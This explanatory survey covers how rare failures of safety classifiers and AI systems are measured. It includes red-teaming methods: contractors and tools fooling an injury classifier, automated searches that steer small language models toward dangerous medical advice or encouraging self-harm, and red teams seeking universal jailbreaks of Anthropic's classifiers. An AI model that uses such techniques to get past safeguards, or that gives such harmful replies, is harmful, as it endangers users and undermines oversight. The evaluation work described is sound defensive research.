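Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a classifier that would almost never fail (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). A language model added one sentence to the opening of a short story, and the classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. A failure was an injurious snippet (the opening plus the new sentence) that the classifier let through.

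The researchers started with a baseline classifier trained on 166,210 labelled snippets. They then used adversarial training, in which people search for failures and researchers add them to the training data. In the first round, contractors wrote failures by hand. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those failures. In the third, contractors edited snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score.

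| | Baseline | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in random test data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The random test data consisted of 100,033 new snippets, each labelled by at least two people. The classifier from the first round missed three injuries and the one from the second missed two. All four classifiers failed on 0.002% or 0.003% of the snippets, rates too close to show which was most reliable.

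One reason the test showed no significant improvement from adversarial training is that the baseline had almost no failures left to remove. Ziegler and colleagues found that they could reject every snippet with an injury score above about 0.2% without making the stories noticeably worse, even though this also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. Another reason is the size of the test set. If adversarial training had fixed half of the baseline's failures and added no new ones, the researchers would have needed at least six snippets that only the baseline got wrong for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. At a baseline failure rate of two in 100,000, finding six would take about 600,000 snippets on average.

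Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that random sampling is a very inefficient way to measure how often such reliable classifiers fail. They suggested trying multilevel splitting, which Parulekar and Liu later adapted to language models.

After adversarial training, the contractors took about twice as long to find failures. (Without the tool, they took 2.2 times as long, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.5.) But these times measure how hard the classifier was for these contractors to fool with their methods. When the researchers attacked it with the same tool, they used different tactics and found more blatant failures. The share of successful attacks could not serve as a failure rate either. The tool accepted only snippets that fooled the classifier, so every classifier failed on 100% of the snippets written against it.

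Later that year, Redwood Research took a more negative view of the results in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes constructing a sentence in which a character dies instantly and gruesomely, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. Many contractors had relied on a few simple tactics, and the researchers had retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. Redwood Research suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the style of these examples. If so, the longer search times show that the contractors' usual tactics had stopped working, but the classifier may have been no safer against other tactics.

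The team didn't think it had shown that adversarial training fails, either, because the classifier was small and had barely learned from the new examples. It would have accepted as safe more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples in the validation set at an ordinary cut-off of 50%, though most of them were injurious.

### Paying people to find confident failures

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to find "unknown unknowns", cases that a classifier gets wrong with high confidence. They tested two classifiers that screened web pages for advertisers. One detected hate speech and the other detected adult content. Workers recruited online earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted, and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. The bonus increased with the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

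In an early version of the task, the incentives strongly affected the search. Workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had labelled as hate speech, because these were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Attenberg and colleagues therefore had to set separate tasks for the two kinds of failure.

They compared the results with those of the usual quality check, which divided the classifier's confidence scores into bands of equal width and drew the same number of random pages from each. The table shows the percentage of pages that were failures.

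| | Hate speech | Adult content |
|---|---|---|
| Pages submitted by paid workers | 27% | over 25% |
| Random pages from each confidence band | 9% | 16% |

They calculated what to expect from a simple random sample, though they didn't test one. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one page of hate speech that it missed. Those 20,000 would also include about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

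The paid workers' advantage is hard to measure from these percentages, because the workers saw the classifier's output before submitting a page and could drop pages it got right. The 27% therefore excludes pages they viewed but didn't submit, while the 9% includes every page in the check. Comparing failures found per hour or per dollar would have been more useful.

The evidence is stronger on what kind of failures each method finds. In a quarter of the failures that workers found, the classifier had passed an offensive page with 100% confidence. Most of the failures from the confidence bands were borderline cases. Attenberg and colleagues also trained a new model on the submitted cases to see whether these cases shared any patterns, and concluded that many belonged to coherent groups that the original classifier had missed. That result doesn't show how common those groups are on the web.

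### Searching groups of similar inputs

A program can also search for confident failures. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats. It could learn to tell them apart by colour alone, and would then be confident that a white dog was a cat. Their method looks for groups of such mistakes:

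1. Take all the inputs that the classifier confidently put in one category, such as "cat".
2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores, each described by a short rule such as "white, with no whiskers".
3. Label one random input from each group.
4. Choose the next group by adding its average result so far to a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for groups with few labels. Label a random input from the group with the highest total, and repeat.

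The bonus stops the program from using every label on the first group in which it finds a failure. The program also gives less weight to older results, because every failure it finds leaves one fewer in that group. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that the method worked on classifiers of images and of the sentiment and subjectivity of text.

They assume that confident failures clump together and that the available features can distinguish the clumps. They point out that if the second assumption is false, no method that learns from earlier failures can do better than a blind search.

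In the message pool, the program may do no better than random sampling even if the failures are clumped together. Suppose it divides the messages into 100 groups of 10,000 and all 100 failures fall into the same group. That group has a failure rate of 1%, so ten labels from it have only a 9.6% chance of including a failure. Until the program finds a failure, it can't tell which group to sample more heavily, and after 1,000 labels spread evenly over the groups it has done no better than random sampling. As with partition testing, the groups help much only if failures make up a substantial share of one of them.

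Estimates of each group's failure rate from the program's results tend to be too low, even though the program draws at random within each group. A group that happens to show no failures early on gets few further labels to correct its low estimate, while a group that happens to show many failures early on gets many further labels to correct its high one.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines this kind of search with paid workers. A program learns simple rules that approximate how the classifier makes its confident predictions, and the workers then look for examples that contradict the rules.

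### Automated searches of language models

Language models can also search for failures, as in BLOOM, an open-source tool in which one language model tests another for an unwanted behaviour. Starting from only a description of the behaviour, the testing model invents scenarios, plays the user in each, and scores the resulting conversations from 0 to 10 for how strongly they show the behaviour. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends BLOOM by using the scores of earlier conversations to revise the testing model's approach. It also steers the tested model's replies towards the behaviour, while favouring wording that the model could plausibly produce without steering.

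The experiments compared the guided search with BLOOM on four small models and eight behaviours, ranging from dangerous medical advice to a harmless habit of bringing up goblins. With the same amount of computing, the guided search got a higher average score in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. For Qwen3.5-4B and encouragement of self-harm, the average rose from 51% of the maximum score to 100%. Both figures come from making several attempts at each of 100 scenarios and keeping one. With a single unguided attempt per scenario, the average was 23.5%.

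A score of 100% doesn't mean that the model always shows the behaviour. To relate scores to frequency, Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary replies were needed for the best one to match the score of one steered reply. Over six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. The increase in score from steering was a poor guide to how rare the behaviour was. In two combinations the increases were similar (48 and 44 points), but matching the steered reply took 63 ordinary replies in one and 898 in the other.

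How two models compare can also depend on the strength of the search. On three of the behaviours, BLOOM made Qwen3.5-4B look more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B, but the guided search found the two about equally unsafe. A better search might also have eliminated the difference in search times between the injury classifiers.

Another weakness of the scores is that the same judge helped choose the conversations and then supplied their final scores, so conversations it overrated were more likely to be chosen. A second language model re-scored the conversations and ranked the methods in much the same order, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. But neither judge's scores estimate frequency. To estimate it from steered replies, Skapars and Manino would have had to reweight them, as Angell and colleagues did.

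### Checking suspected triggers on fresh data

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built a tool called AdaVision, which helps people find groups of images that a classifier gets wrong:

1. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign".
2. The program retrieves matching images from a collection of five billion and runs the classifier on them.
3. The user marks some of the results as passes, failures or off-topic.
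4. The program combines the topic with up to three of the marked images, preferably failures, and retrieves more images like them.

After a few rounds with AdaVision, a user may notice, for example, that the failures are mostly stop signs partly covered in snow, and change the search topic to match. GPT-3 then suggests more topics based on those with the most failures so far. In a study of 40 people, in sessions of 15 to 20 minutes, users found almost twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that searched by topic alone.

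The images retrieved during this process can't be used to estimate how often the classifier fails on snowy stop signs, because the program searched for images that resembled the classifier's failures. The topic may also not be a real weakness of the classifier. Gao and colleagues warn that groups formed automatically from the errors in a test set can fit a few errors by chance and not predict errors on new data. This is especially likely when the classifier makes few errors.

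Gao and colleagues therefore tested each group on new images. For every topic, they retrieved images using only the topic's name, left out any that users had already seen, and labelled the first 50 that fitted the topic. They did the same for groups from Domino, a program that clusters a classifier's errors and writes a caption for each cluster. Users had searched for failures of ViT-H/14, a large network that is the first classifier in the table, and Gao and colleagues reused those topics for the second classifier.

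| Source of the groups | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain photos of the same objects | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino (two versions) | 8.6% and 7.3% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Models usually failed much less often on Domino's groups than on AdaVision's. One caption described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it. The caption described some of the errors but not their cause. The table makes Domino look better than it was because it leaves out captions that made no sense or didn't mention the object. These were 62% of the captions from one version of Domino and 33% from the other.

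Even in AdaVision's groups, ViT-H/14 was right about 70% of the time, so the topics identify conditions that make failure more likely. None of these rates measures how common those conditions are in ordinary use. The 50 images were also the closest matches to the topic's name, so they might differ from a random selection of such images. A check on images from Google gave a similar failure rate, 23% compared with 27% for the original collection.

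New images can also test whether retraining has fixed a failure. Gao and colleagues retrained ViT-H/14 on 20 images from each topic, and its accuracy on new images from the same topics rose from 73% to 91%. They also tested it on contrasting topics to see whether it had learned a new shortcut. For example, the model had mistaken bananas on kitchen counters for microwaves, so after retraining it on those images, they checked whether it could still recognise microwaves. Accuracy on the contrasting topics didn't fall.

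The message auditor can estimate how many failures a suspected trigger causes by labeling a fresh random sample of messages that contain it. Suppose a search finds ten failures, all with the same odd spelling, and a program finds 240 unread messages that also contain it. The auditor labels 48 of these at random, and 18 are failures. That suggests about 90 failures among the 240, or 100 with the original ten. The 95% interval for this total is about 70 to 130, which is far more precise than an estimate from labeling 1,000 messages chosen at random from the whole collection.

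This works because the search only has to suggest a possible trigger. The program counts the messages with the spelling, and the random labels measure how often the classifier fails on them. If the auditor suspected five triggers, each would need its own fresh sample, and at 48 labels each, the five samples would use about a quarter of the budget. The total for all five would still be only a lower estimate of the failures in the pool, since it leaves out failures from any trigger the search missed. A trigger is also much harder to check if nobody can describe it precisely enough for a program to find it.

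### Audits that can stop at any time

Auditors often stop searching once the results look convincing. This undermines ordinary significance tests, which assume that the results don't affect the sample size. An auditor who recalculates a p-value after every label will eventually get a significant result, even if there is nothing to find.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, propose a test that remains valid however the auditor uses earlier results to choose what to test next and when to stop. It sets two null hypotheses against each other:

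- **The model's null:** the classifier meets a target accuracy in every group that makes up at least a certain share of inputs.
- **The auditor's null:** by the time the auditor has used a budget of m labels, the search will have settled on groups in which the classifier misses the target.

Rejecting the model's null means that the classifier has a failing group. Rejecting the auditor's null means that it has passed this particular audit.

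The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money, chooses a group to bet against, and labels a random example from it. Suppose the target accuracy is 90% and the auditor bets that the true accuracy is 70%. Each label multiplies the money by the probability of that result at 70% accuracy, divided by its probability at 90%:

- a failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3
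- a success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78

If the accuracy is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average. When every group meets the target, the auditor therefore cannot profit on average, however they choose groups. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5%. The auditor can stop as soon as the money reaches 20 units and report a failing group, with at most that chance of a false alarm.

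Three failures in a row would be enough, because they multiply the money by 27. Four failures and five successes would also be enough, because they multiply it by about 23. If the group's true accuracy is 70%, the auditor will need roughly 20 labels.

The auditor can pick any group for any reason, but has to draw the example from it at random. The workers in *Beat the Machine* could see how the classifier had labeled a page and submit only pages they thought it had labeled wrongly. Their submissions couldn't count as bets, because a bet has to be placed before the result is known.

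Testing the auditor's null means betting in the opposite direction, so that successes make money. These bets start only at the m-th label. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because a search that has found nothing might still succeed within its budget. With a target of 90% and a bet that the accuracy is 95%, a success multiplies the money by about 1.06 and a failure halves it. Even with no failures, the money takes 56 labels to grow 20-fold.

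Zhou and colleagues tested the method on simulated answers to science questions, with extra errors planted in chemistry, and on a real system that uses a language model to extract information about patients' lives from clinical notes. In the first test, an auditor who already knew the failing group typically needed 15 to 25 labels to expose it. In the second, the system's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of information. A program that learned from each label, without being told the categories, concentrated on the low-accuracy ones. Auditing strategies fixed in advance found the planted failures less often and frequently passed systems that had them.

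These passes weren't statistical errors. A pass shows only that, at or after the m-th label, the auditor tested at least one group that met the target. For a pass to show that every group meets the target, the search must be good enough to eventually settle on a failing group whenever there is one. Even then, the two hypotheses become exact opposites only as the budget grows without limit. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming that a system is robust in general because it has passed a weak audit.

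The minimum group size matters just as much for rare triggers. In the experiments it was 5% of inputs, which would be 50,000 messages in the auditor's pool. A group of that size containing all 100 failures would have an accuracy of 99.8%, so it would be correct to pass the message classifier. The auditor could lower the minimum to 0.01%, but would then have to think of a group that consists largely of messages with the trigger. The auditor could also test only harmful messages. If there are 1,000 of them, the 100 failures make up 10%, and labelling three of those failures would be enough to expose the group. But the auditor would have to label messages to find out which are harmful.

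## Records from classifiers in use

The operator of a live classifier has no complete set of correct labels to check an estimate against, only the classifier's decisions and the labels that reviewers have produced so far. Many published figures leave out whatever the classifier missed. For example, the proactive rate is the share of removed content that a platform found before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) put this rate at over 97% for hate speech, but acknowledged that it doesn't show what the company is missing. The calculation excludes hate speech that nobody found, which is a form of verification bias. To learn about misses, an operator has to label content that the classifier let through.

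### Samples of views

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates prevalence, the percentage of all content views that were views of content that broke the company's rules. Reviewers label a sample of views, judging the whole post even if the viewer saw only part of it. As Facebook (2019) explained, a post seen a million times is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post seen once.

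Sampling views is a good way to measure what users are exposed to, but it makes failures that few people see even rarer in the sample. Suppose 1,000 messages in the message pool have 10,000 readers each, and all the others, including the 100 failures, have one reader each. The failures are 0.01% of the messages but only 0.0009% of the views.

Prevalence depends on more than the classifier's miss rate. Facebook listed four reasons why people see violating content: the platform found it too late, it was waiting for review, a reviewer wrongly left it up, or nobody detected it. Hiring more reviewers could lower prevalence without any change to the classifier.

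For some types of violation, Meta uses stratified sampling. For example, if violations were more common in Groups than in Feed, it would sample views in Groups at a higher rate, partly to reduce the uncertainty of the estimate. For the rarest types, reviewers often find too few violations to estimate their prevalence, so Meta reports only an upper limit. Meta gives the example of a 0.04% limit for terrorist propaganda, or 4 views in 10,000.

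By the rule of three, finding no violations in 7,500 randomly chosen views would give an upper limit of 0.04% on the violation rate, however low the true rate was. Meta warns that a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in such a limit may not reflect a real change.

The samples cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not private conversations on Messenger or Instagram Direct. They therefore cannot include a trigger that occurs only in private messages.

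### Days without a single violation

*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) described how Facebook calculated such limits at the time. The company had hundreds of policy groups and collected about 1,000 labels a day for most of them. Some violations were as rare as one item in 100,000, and on many days reviewers found none, even though the sampling favoured suspicious items.

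Facebook had previously used bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the labelled one and measures how much the estimate varies between them. If the labelled sample contains no violations, neither do the new ones, so the upper limit on the violation rate is zero. The replacement method divides items into 5 to 10 buckets by classifier score and starts with a weak prior for the violation rate in each. With five buckets, the prior is equivalent to having seen a fifth of a violation and a fifth of a harmless item in each bucket. A bucket with 1,000 labelled items and no violations then gets an estimated rate of about 0.02% instead of zero. The overall estimate weights each bucket's rate by the bucket's share of all items.

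Torabi and colleagues tested this on real scores with simulated labels. When the true prevalence was 0.03%, their upper limits were reliable with more than 20,000 labels. With fewer labels, bootstrapping often gave limits that were far too low. For a policy with a prevalence of 0.26%, the new methods needed about 50,000 labels and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000. They assumed that labels are correct and that the violation rate depends only on the score, so they didn't test the effect of reviewer errors.

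Collecting 30,000 labels at 1,000 a day takes a month, and a monthly average hides short rises in prevalence. If prevalence jumped from 0.03% to 0.3% for one day, the 30-day average would rise only to 0.039%. Such jumps matter because a sharp rise usually means that someone is exploiting a weakness in the classifier.

### Strata based on a classifier's score

YouTube's equivalent of prevalence is the violative view rate, the percentage of video views that violate its rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned, assessed how YouTube estimates this rate. YouTube divides views into five strata, four by classifier score and one for videos without a score, such as those uploaded just before sampling. It reallocates the labels among the strata every day, using violation rates from the previous 90 days.

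Barnett constructed a hypothetical day with 4,000 labels, divided by YouTube's method. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Labels | Violations found, on average | Share of all violating views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 | 25% |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 | 25% |
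| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 | 25% |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 | 5% |

The overall rate is 0.2%, and the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 1.7 times as many labels to match this precision. But a fifth of all violating views are in the lowest-risk stratum, where reviewers find one violation a day on average and none on 35% of days. Each violation they find there adds 0.038 percentage points to that day's estimate.

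Over a quarter, the samples are large enough to expose quite rare triggers. If a new trigger caused violations on one view in 10,000, all in the lowest-risk stratum, reviewers would label about 24 of these views in a quarter. The published rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, about the width of the interval that Google's *Transparency Report* gives for the last quarter of 2024 (0.08% to 0.09%). The trigger would be much easier to find in the reviewers' records than in the published rate, provided someone noticed what the 24 views had in common.

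Barnett found the method statistically sound, but he didn't evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions, and he had no access to the underlying data. He suggested that YouTube compare the 90-day averages with shorter ones, which would reflect recent changes sooner. YouTube says that its confidence intervals don't account for reviewer quality and that the rate excludes spam and livestreams.

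### Weights based on a classifier's score

Pinterest goes further and gives every item its own probability of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for over a year. Each item gets a sampling weight of

C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views it received that day and s is the risk score from the company's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the sample favours popular and suspicious items, and ε is a small constant that keeps every viewed item's chance above zero. An item's selection probability p is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. If Y is 1 for a violating item and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is

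(sum of C × Y/p) / (sum of C/p)

with both sums over the labelled items. This is the self-normalised form of importance sampling. When both exponents are 1, the views cancel out and each labelled item counts in proportion to 1/(s + ε). A violating item with a score of 0.001 therefore counts about 500 times as much as one with a score of 0.5.

For three policy areas, the share of violating items in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share in a sample of the same size weighted only by views. As in the message pool, the gain in accuracy can be much smaller than the gain in failures found, so Pinterest may not be able to reduce the number of labels by the same factors and keep the same accuracy.

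Pinterest also reports that replacing human reviewers with a language model cut the cost per thousand labels by about 95%. This lets the company budget for 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day in each policy area, which is typically enough to detect a week-to-week change in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%. A new trigger that raises prevalence by less than this would probably go unnoticed.

Dobi and colleagues keep the actual prevalence confidential, so they illustrate the gain in accuracy with a simulation of 300,000 items, 0.5% of which are violations. Weighting by score gave narrower confidence intervals. In the score distributions they chose, only about one violating item in 6,000 scores below 0.2, the average score of harmless items, so a simulation with 1,500 violations would usually contain none that the safety models confidently passed. The simulation therefore shows how the method performs when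 the score is a good guide, and it omits the failures that cause the largest errors. It also set ε to one millionth, which is far too small to limit the weights as a substantial share of ordinary draws would.

When Pinterest updates its risk score, it samples with both the old and the new versions and checks that the estimates agree. This can catch some mistakes, but if both versions give certain violations a very low score, both samples will usually miss them and the estimates will agree anyway.

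### When the reviewers change

A platform's published prevalence can change without any change in what users see. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributed this to better reviewer training and workflow changes that affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the same explanation for most of that quarter's increases in several categories.

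The confidence intervals didn't account for errors in the labels. If the new labels are more accurate, the earlier ones missed perhaps a third of the violations in the sample, yet the earlier interval was only 0.01 points wide.

In the first half of 2026, the reported prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta had said in March that its next reports would also reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, so some of the fall could come from a change in labelling, and the published ranges don't show how much.

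A change in the rules can have a similar effect. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised the violative view rate. Some videos became violations even though neither they nor the classifier's output on them had changed.

If an operator knows how often its labellers err, it can correct for this. Dobi and colleagues give the standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

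true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of violations that the labeller catches, and f is the share of harmless items it wrongly labels as violations. Suppose r is 90%, f is 0.1%, and the true rate is 0.01%, as in the message pool. The measured rate is then 0.109%, and the formula recovers the true rate exactly if the operator has the correct r and f. But if the operator thinks f is 0.05%, the corrected rate is about 0.07%, roughly seven times the true rate, and if the operator thinks f is 0.15%, the corrected rate is negative. Pinterest prefers to monitor r and f over time and leave its main figure uncorrected.

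Labelling mistakes are especially harmful in a weighted sample. If the labeller wrongly marks a harmless, very low-scoring item as a violation, the mistake gets the same large weight as a real miss. Pinterest keeps the sampled items so that people can check those that most influence the estimate.

### Correct removals and missed violations

Meta also publishes its enforcement precision, the percentage of removals that were correct. This averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Precision concerns false positives, and their rate depends heavily on the denominator. In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten removals was a mistake, but mistaken removals made up less than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content users produced.

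Meta's precision and prevalence figures are not enough to calculate recall, which depends on how many violating posts stayed up. Precision covers only removed content, and prevalence is a fraction of views rather than of posts. A prevalence of 0.1% could come from one violating post with a million views or from a million violating posts with one view each.

Outside researchers have even less information about other platforms. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found that only Facebook, YouTube and Snap published prevalence figures, and that Facebook's exact method was unclear.

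### The elusion test

Lawyers face a similar problem when one side in a lawsuit must hand over all the relevant documents from a large collection. A classifier ranks the documents, people review those above a cut-off, and the rest are discarded. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate the elusion rate, which is the fraction of discarded documents that are relevant.

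A classifier can have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents. The classifier selects 50,000, of which 10,000 are relevant, and discards 950,000. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones, so the elusion rate is about 1%. At that rate, the discarded documents include about 9,500 relevant ones. The classifier therefore found 10,000 of about 19,500 relevant documents, a recall of about 51%.

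With 15 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, the 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.56% to 1.65%, so recall could be anywhere from 39% to 65%. If 1% of irrelevant documents were mislabelled as relevant, those errors could also account for all 15.

Recall can be low even when a sample of the documents a classifier rejected contains no relevant ones. By the rule of three, the elusion rate (the share of rejected documents that are relevant) could still be as high as 0.2%, or 1,900 missed documents. If the classifier found 10,000 relevant documents, its recall could be as low as 84%. If relevant documents are rare and it found only 1,000, its recall could be as low as 34%.

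The test also gives every relevant document equal weight. Suppose 95 discarded documents discuss the disputed deal under a code name that the classifier never learned. They make up one in 10,000 of the discarded documents, so a sample of 1,500 has only a 14% chance of including at least one. These documents could decide the case, but they would barely affect the elusion rate.

### Safety classifiers on language models

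Some developers of language models use classifiers to block requests and answers about dangerous subjects, such as mass-casualty weapons. They measure false refusals by running the classifier on a sample of real conversations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that its classifiers increased refusals in production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer system. Nearly all ordinary conversations are presumably harmless, so these figures should be close to the rate of false refusals.

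To look for misses, the company relied on red teams, people who try to get past the classifiers. For the 2025 paper, they spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version and didn't find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. The 0.38-point increase was measured on a later version. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming on the 2026 system, no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. An attack that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a miss.

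The refusal rate and the red team's success rate can't be added to get an overall error rate, because they have different denominators. The refusal rate is a fraction of ordinary conversations, whereas the success rate is a fraction of attempts by people who were looking for failures and adapted their approach to what had worked. For example, if the classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of conversations and the red team succeeds in 0.01% of its attempts, it would be meaningless to report an error rate of 0.06%.

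To estimate how many attacks the classifier misses in use, the developer would need to know how many conversations are attacks and how closely those attacks resemble the red team's. If a million conversations include 100 attacks with the same 0.01% success rate, the expected number of misses is 0.01. With 100,000 attacks, it is 10. If one attacker publishes a method that works, nearly all of those 100,000 attacks could succeed.

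A developer could instead run an elusion test on the conversations that the classifier allowed. This would estimate the miss rate in real traffic, but even if reviewers found no misses in a random sample of 10,000 conversations, the upper limit on that rate would be 0.03%, or 300 misses per million allowed conversations. Reviewers would also need enough expertise to recognise a dangerous answer, and the developer would need permission for them to read users' conversations.

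### Traffic that reacts to the classifier

The message pool stays the same while the auditor works, but live traffic changes. When a platform starts to block an odd spelling, senders can switch to another. An estimate from last month's messages then covers failures that may have become less common, and it provides little information about failures on the new spelling.

The classifier also changes which content remains for auditors to sample. Torabi and colleagues found that the violation rate among items still on the platform often dropped at the highest scores, because the platform had already removed a disproportionate share of the violations there. A score that ranks all new posts well can therefore be poor at finding the violations that remain.

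User reports are independent of the classifier, but they can be incomplete. Pinterest found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports, partly because some people don't report harmful content they sought out. An operator who samples only reported or high-scoring content will miss a new trigger that affects neither reports nor scores. Random samples of current traffic can find it, but if it appears in one message in 10,000, labeling a thousand messages a day would find an example about once every ten days on average.
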